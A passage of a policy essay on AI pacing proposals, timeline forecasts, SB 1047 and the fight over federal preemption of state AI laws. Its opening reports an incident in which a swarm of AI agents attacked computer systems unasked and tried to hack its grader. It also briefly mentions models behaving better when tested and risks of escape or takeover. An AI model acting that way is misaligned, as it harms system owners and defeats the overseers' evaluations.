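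He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei fears that a similar one could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. In Kelly's terms, the incident was a small loss that gave warning of a much larger one. This gives some support to the reader who thought it was possible to bet on AI a fraction at a time.

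Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time. Trying to solve alignment on 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, and Axios also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

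On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. The most novel element is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic began with a voluntary wait of 14 days and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI's benefits, thinks safe AI is possible, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

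The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months before, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of such AI arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

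The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' own model had put the chance of a speed-up of the size they infer at less than 4 per cent, and they aren't sure why it was wrong, so the exact months it predicts deserve little trust. But they also tried simpler methods that ignore further acceleration, and those gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

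*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replies to Amodei and estimates how long each measure would delay the automation of AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks, and postponing the pretraining run would delay it by two or three days. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He wants companies to pause as soon as possible and governments then to negotiate an international deal.

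The same group has the plan that comes closest to slowing AI and speeding up everything else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies shift most of their computing power away from making models more capable, and that auditors check how they use it. In its example, the share used for that research falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Doctors and engineers could use today's AI more, but would wait longer for the next one. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the research share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

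Some accelerationists might accept pacing too. Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) adapts a military saying about not rushing to sum up the idea: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". AI enthusiasts should want to avoid any accident that would frighten the public and its regulators, and the history of nuclear power offers some support for this. Someone can accept this argument for pacing without believing that AI might kill everyone.

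People can agree on "pacing" partly because the word is vague. Anton Leicht, who reported on the 2025 conference, compares pacing to "flattening the curve" and prefers it to a pause, after which development might resume in worse conditions. But Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. A two-week wait and a year's delay both count, so some of the agreement may disappear once legislators have to choose how long to delay.

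### China and the leading companies

The usual objection to slowing AI is that China won't slow down. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that America has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland accepts that the lead limits how long America can slow down alone. The lead is much shorter than the years of slowdown he thinks are necessary, so he wants a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

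So the two men disagree mainly about how much time safety needs. America may be able to take a year or two without anyone's permission, but taking ten would depend on negotiation. There has been a little negotiation already. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Racing might not protect America's lead anyway. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training an automated researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

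Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but argues that a slower pace would also benefit them by giving them time to deal with the overhangs that rapid advances in their models create. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, complains that the companies kept releasing models that beat their previous records after endorsing pacing.

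Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the November essay, according to Parekh, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to cost the company much. The plan could still be good for the public as well as for Anthropic. But Lifland's estimate that the postponed training run would delay dangerous AI by two or three days is a better reason for scepticism than anyone's motives.

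### Alexander since 2024

In the six months after his conference report, Alexander helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast of how AI could go wrong. It describes AI taking over AI research and then offers two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown", though the group insisted they were predicting, not recommending. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

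Alexander still extrapolates from past trends. Steven Pinker doubts that AI will become superintelligent. In an October 2026 reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that each generation of models has been more intelligent than the last. He expects the trend to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just before AI overtakes people.

Alexander's essay "Against SURA", from the same autumn, annoyed many of his allies. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about AI should stop building it whatever their rivals do, and that their employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains that Alexander's first choice, "Plan A", is still a global pause. But Alexander thinks a pause probably won't happen, and wants to preserve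 a fallback, "Plan C", in which the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of those that don't. He thinks that if the careful people all leave, careless people will build AI instead. Two years after making fun of people who feared AI and supported it anyway, he was defending people who feared AI and worked on it, though because of the race between companies rather than loyalty to progress.

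In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that Plan C amounts to racing, because the good companies speed up, build the dangerous system first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Buterin finds this functionally the same as the openly nationalistic argument for beating everyone else, since every side believes it is the good one. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his second choice, after a pause that includes governments, is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that they might fail to agree on one.

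In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander picked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In a stronger version, a company could stop its research on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody else paused. It would lose some of its lead but keep its careful employees, so Plan C would still be available if the attempt failed.

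## Regulation, SB 1047 and the power of the states

The conference-goers' complaint about regulation was narrower than a libertarian's. According to Astral Codex Ten, everyone agreed that governments should regulate for safety, quality and the environment, but thought the existing rules were so badly designed that they made all three worse. Someone with this view can consistently support looser rules for reactors and strict rules for AI, as long as people know how to design good AI rules.

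### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave, which people below hear as a boom that rattles their windows. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in the United States. People objected to the noise, but the rule limits speed, so a manufacturer gains nothing under it by building a quiet supersonic aircraft. Alexander mistakenly writes that Congress imposed the ban. Because it is an FAA rule, the agency can lift it without a new law, though he had heard that this would take 10 to 15 years of environmental impact reports.

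In January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound over California without an audible boom reaching the ground. That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and to judge supersonic aircraft by their noise. The agency therefore needs to know how much noise is acceptable. NASA built the X-59, which first flew in October 2025, to help answer that question. It plans to fly the aircraft over American towns and ask residents how much the thump it makes bothered them.

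American regulators require nuclear plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The problem is that this rule has no fixed stopping point. Alexander, following Yglesias, imagines a company that invents a reactor that costs half as much as existing ones and is twice as safe. The regulator replies that the company can now afford more safety, and keeps demanding it until the new reactor costs as much as the old ones. Reactors therefore never get cheaper, and people keep burning coal.

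Alexander would replace ALARA with a fixed safety target, perhaps a thousand times safer than coal. Nuclear power is already close to that. Our World in Data estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear, which makes nuclear roughly 800 times safer. His target would in effect keep safety near its present level and let inventors work on lowering the price.

His example exaggerates the written rule, which concerns radiation doses, not the whole cost of a plant, and requires operators to take expense into account. But a dose the regulator accepts this year may be too high once somebody invents cheaper shielding. In May 2025 Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider ALARA and consider fixed limits, with final rules due within eighteen months. In January 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, dropped ALARA from his department's rules.

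Congress has also acted on environmental reviews, which Alexander blamed for part of the five to ten years of delay that large solar projects face. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law that shortens the reviews of energy projects and narrows the criteria for requiring the most thorough kind, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). The conference-goers expected better rules to help both the economy and the environment, but many Democrats objected that this law, which had support from both parties, weakened the reviews.

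A limit on the harm itself is harder to write for AI. Anyone can measure a sonic boom with a microphone. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves fail and from decades of running reactors. There is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and no agreed list of the parts whose failure would cause one. If legislators capped the risk of extinction at one in a million per year, inspectors could not tell whether a company had met the limit.

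AI laws therefore rely on things people can check, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, how the model did on tests, and whether the company wrote a safety plan and followed it. Any of these can fail in the same way as the speed limit. A small model might be dangerous, and a capable one might behave better when it recognises a test.

This makes ALARA look more sensible for AI than for reactors. When nobody knows how large a danger is, a duty to do whatever is reasonable can become stricter as people learn more, while a fixed limit stays based on what legislators believed when they set it.

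### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, a limit that was easy to check. It also covered some expensive modifications of such models. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had an open-ended duty to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

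Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and the actors' union. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed it. After Wiener accepted some of its amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Alexander supported the bill, and Dean Ball, who was also at the conference, opposed it.

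Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, nineteen days before the conference opened. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a model in a risky setting.

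Newsom's first objection resembles the complaint about supersonic flight, that the law restricts something easy to measure instead of the harm. Unlike the 1973 rule, which bans supersonic speed itself, SB 1047 didn't ban large models. It used size only to determine which companies had duties, and the main duty was about harm. His alternative, judging AI by where people use it, would also do little about the AI worriers' main fear, a system that is dangerous wherever it runs.

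At the session on SB 1047, somebody claimed that California's legislators pass virtually any bill, because they are busy and hate disappointing people, and then leave the decision to the governor. The lobbyists and California experts in the room disagreed vehemently about this. Legislators do let vetoes stand, and last overrode one in 1979. The only thing everyone agreed on was respect for Wiener, even among people who made their careers out of thwarting him. He also wrote several of California's main laws to allow more housing, so many progress advocates had reason to support that work, even though some of them fought SB 1047.

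### The pork case

The legal point that most interested Alexander at the session was that New York or Texas could have passed the same bill, even though the big AI companies are based in California. A company has to obey the law wherever it does business, and giving up a large state is almost never worth the loss. His example was Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from pigs kept in cruel conditions. California raises few pigs, so the law mostly changes how farmers in other states treat theirs, and Alexander writes that the Supreme Court "said this was fine".

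The case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Court decided 5–4 in May 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. It concerned the "dormant" Commerce Clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and the Court has long inferred that states may not unduly restrict that trade even when Congress has passed no law about it. The pork producers wanted a near-automatic ban on state laws that in practice control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this, and the majority pointed out that many, if not most, state laws affect people outside the state.

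Under an older precedent, a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices split over whether the producers had shown a substantial burden, and over whether judges can weigh such burdens against benefits at all, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023).

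| Justices | Did the producers plausibly claim a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against the benefits? | Did the law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Yes |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes, for some laws | Yes |
| Barrett | Yes | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | No, they would have sent the case back |

Five justices thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, and six thought courts could sometimes weigh burdens against a law's benefits. Proposition 12 survived because Barrett thought no court could weigh the producers' costs against Californians' moral objection to cruelty.

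Alexander's summary is right about the result, but an AI law might be easier to challenge than he implies. Such a law would aim to prevent deaths and damage, which Barrett might find easier than disgust at pig crates to weigh against a company's costs. If she did, there could be five votes for letting a challenge go ahead. The challenger would still have to show that the law imposes a heavy burden, and publishing a safety plan costs a company like Google very little. The Court also did not decide what happens when two states make conflicting demands, which is what the AI industry says it fears.

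States may also have trouble regulating the stage of AI development that worries people most, when a company uses a model internally before releasing anything. An intelligence explosion could begin at that stage. Proposition 12 applies to meat sold in California, but a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only for its own research would sell nothing to Californians, so California would probably have a weaker case for regulating it.

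Alexander infers from the legal point that threats to leave California were empty, because leaving "would make no difference". He is right that a company couldn't escape the law by moving its head office if it kept its Californian customers. He also calls it deceptive to say that Musk backed the bill only because his AI company, xAI, was outside California. That claim was also factually wrong, since xAI had its headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area.

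But a company can threaten to leave to punish the state, even if leaving wouldn't exempt it from the law. California would lose jobs and the income tax of some very well-paid people. In July 2024 Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a California law about schools and transgender pupils, although the move would not change that law. Companies also sometimes withhold products from large markets, as Meta did that summer when it kept an AI model out of the European Union because of uncertainty over the rules there. So the threats weren't quite empty, although a company that carried them out would have harmed its own business considerably to avoid writing a safety plan.

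### Congress moves first

Alexander predicted that if too many states made too many confusing rules, Congress would probably pass a law to sort things out. But the push in Congress began before any state had enacted a law like SB 1047. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language by November. That language didn't become law either.

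Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he set up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can, and has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that six months after Trump's warning, states were regulating AI more than before.

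The main state laws on catastrophic risk have turned out to be fairly similar. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out SB 1047's outside audits and shutdown requirement. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act a few days after Trump's order, with changes that brought it closer to California's law. One remaining difference is that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days, but a company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours.

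The session was right that a state other than California could regulate AI, but the conflict that Alexander expected to push Congress to act has been mild, at least on catastrophic risk. The industry has a stronger complaint about the hundreds of state bills on other subjects, such as hiring and chatbots. But complaints don't necessarily lead to legislation. By 2023, opponents of Proposition 12 had introduced a bill to override such laws in two successive Congresses, and it had not passed.

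### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

Alexander heard at the conference that Texas had approved more solar power over the past few years than all other states combined, partly because it has its own grid and less bureaucracy. This favourite example of progress advocates supports letting states set their own rules, so those who dislike state AI laws have to explain why AI is different. Texas can build solar farms without California's permission and show other states the benefits, but an AI company that wants to sell to the whole country has to meet the demands of the strictest large state. One strict state can therefore set the rule for everybody, which is a good reason for an accelerationist to prefer a single federal law.

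An AI worrier might also prefer a federal law to state laws if it were strong enough. Ball (2025), in *The Future and Its Friends*, proposed an alliance between accelerationists and people worried about safety, beginning with federal preemption of "problematic" state laws. He thought both groups favored technological change in a society where few people did. Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, describes the "grand bargain" that people discussed at The Curve in 2025. Those worried about safety would get federal rules for the most advanced models, and accelerationists would get rid of the state laws they detested. Most people he spoke to would have accepted the deal if the decision had been theirs. The obstacle was distrust, since many of them had fought each other over SB 1047 and each side suspected the other of planning to cheat.

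Each side had reason to be cautious about trading preemption for safety rules. Preemption takes effect as soon as the law does, but safety rules only work if an agency enforces them and someone updates them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that partly addressed this by limiting preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, both representatives were among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced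 AI* (2026).

By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators were negotiating another, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. Cruz had been the moratorium's main champion in the Senate in 2025, so his involvement suggests that even opponents of state laws now expected to give something in return for overriding them.

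### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

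This is close to the fixed limit on the harm itself that the conference-goers wanted for aircraft and reactors. But the government would have to prove that the harm was *imminent*, which is a demanding standard for a danger that might give little warning. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court wouldn't have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

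Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would override the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois, but Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would set no standards for evaluators and would not let the Commerce Department create any, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He thinks its provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research are better.

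Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the preemption language and leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply and rejects much of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. He believes the government can already do this in practice, as it did with Anthropic's model Fable 5, but only in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

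Cimino cited the Atomic Energy Act as an example of ordinary federal preemption. Progress advocates may not find that reassuring, since the Act put reactor safety under a single national regulator, which then applied ALARA in every state. Speakers at the conference had accused nuclear companies of lobbying for burdensome safety rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of much the same in October 2025. A year later, safety advocates were accusing Anthropic of writing rules too weak to constrain the company. Both accusations could be right at different times, but the leaked draft is better evidence for the safety advocates' accusation.

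In December 2026 there was still no federal law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah lawmaker, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate were debating preemption at the start of the month while the states kept the lead. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard has become possible. A bill to set one would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
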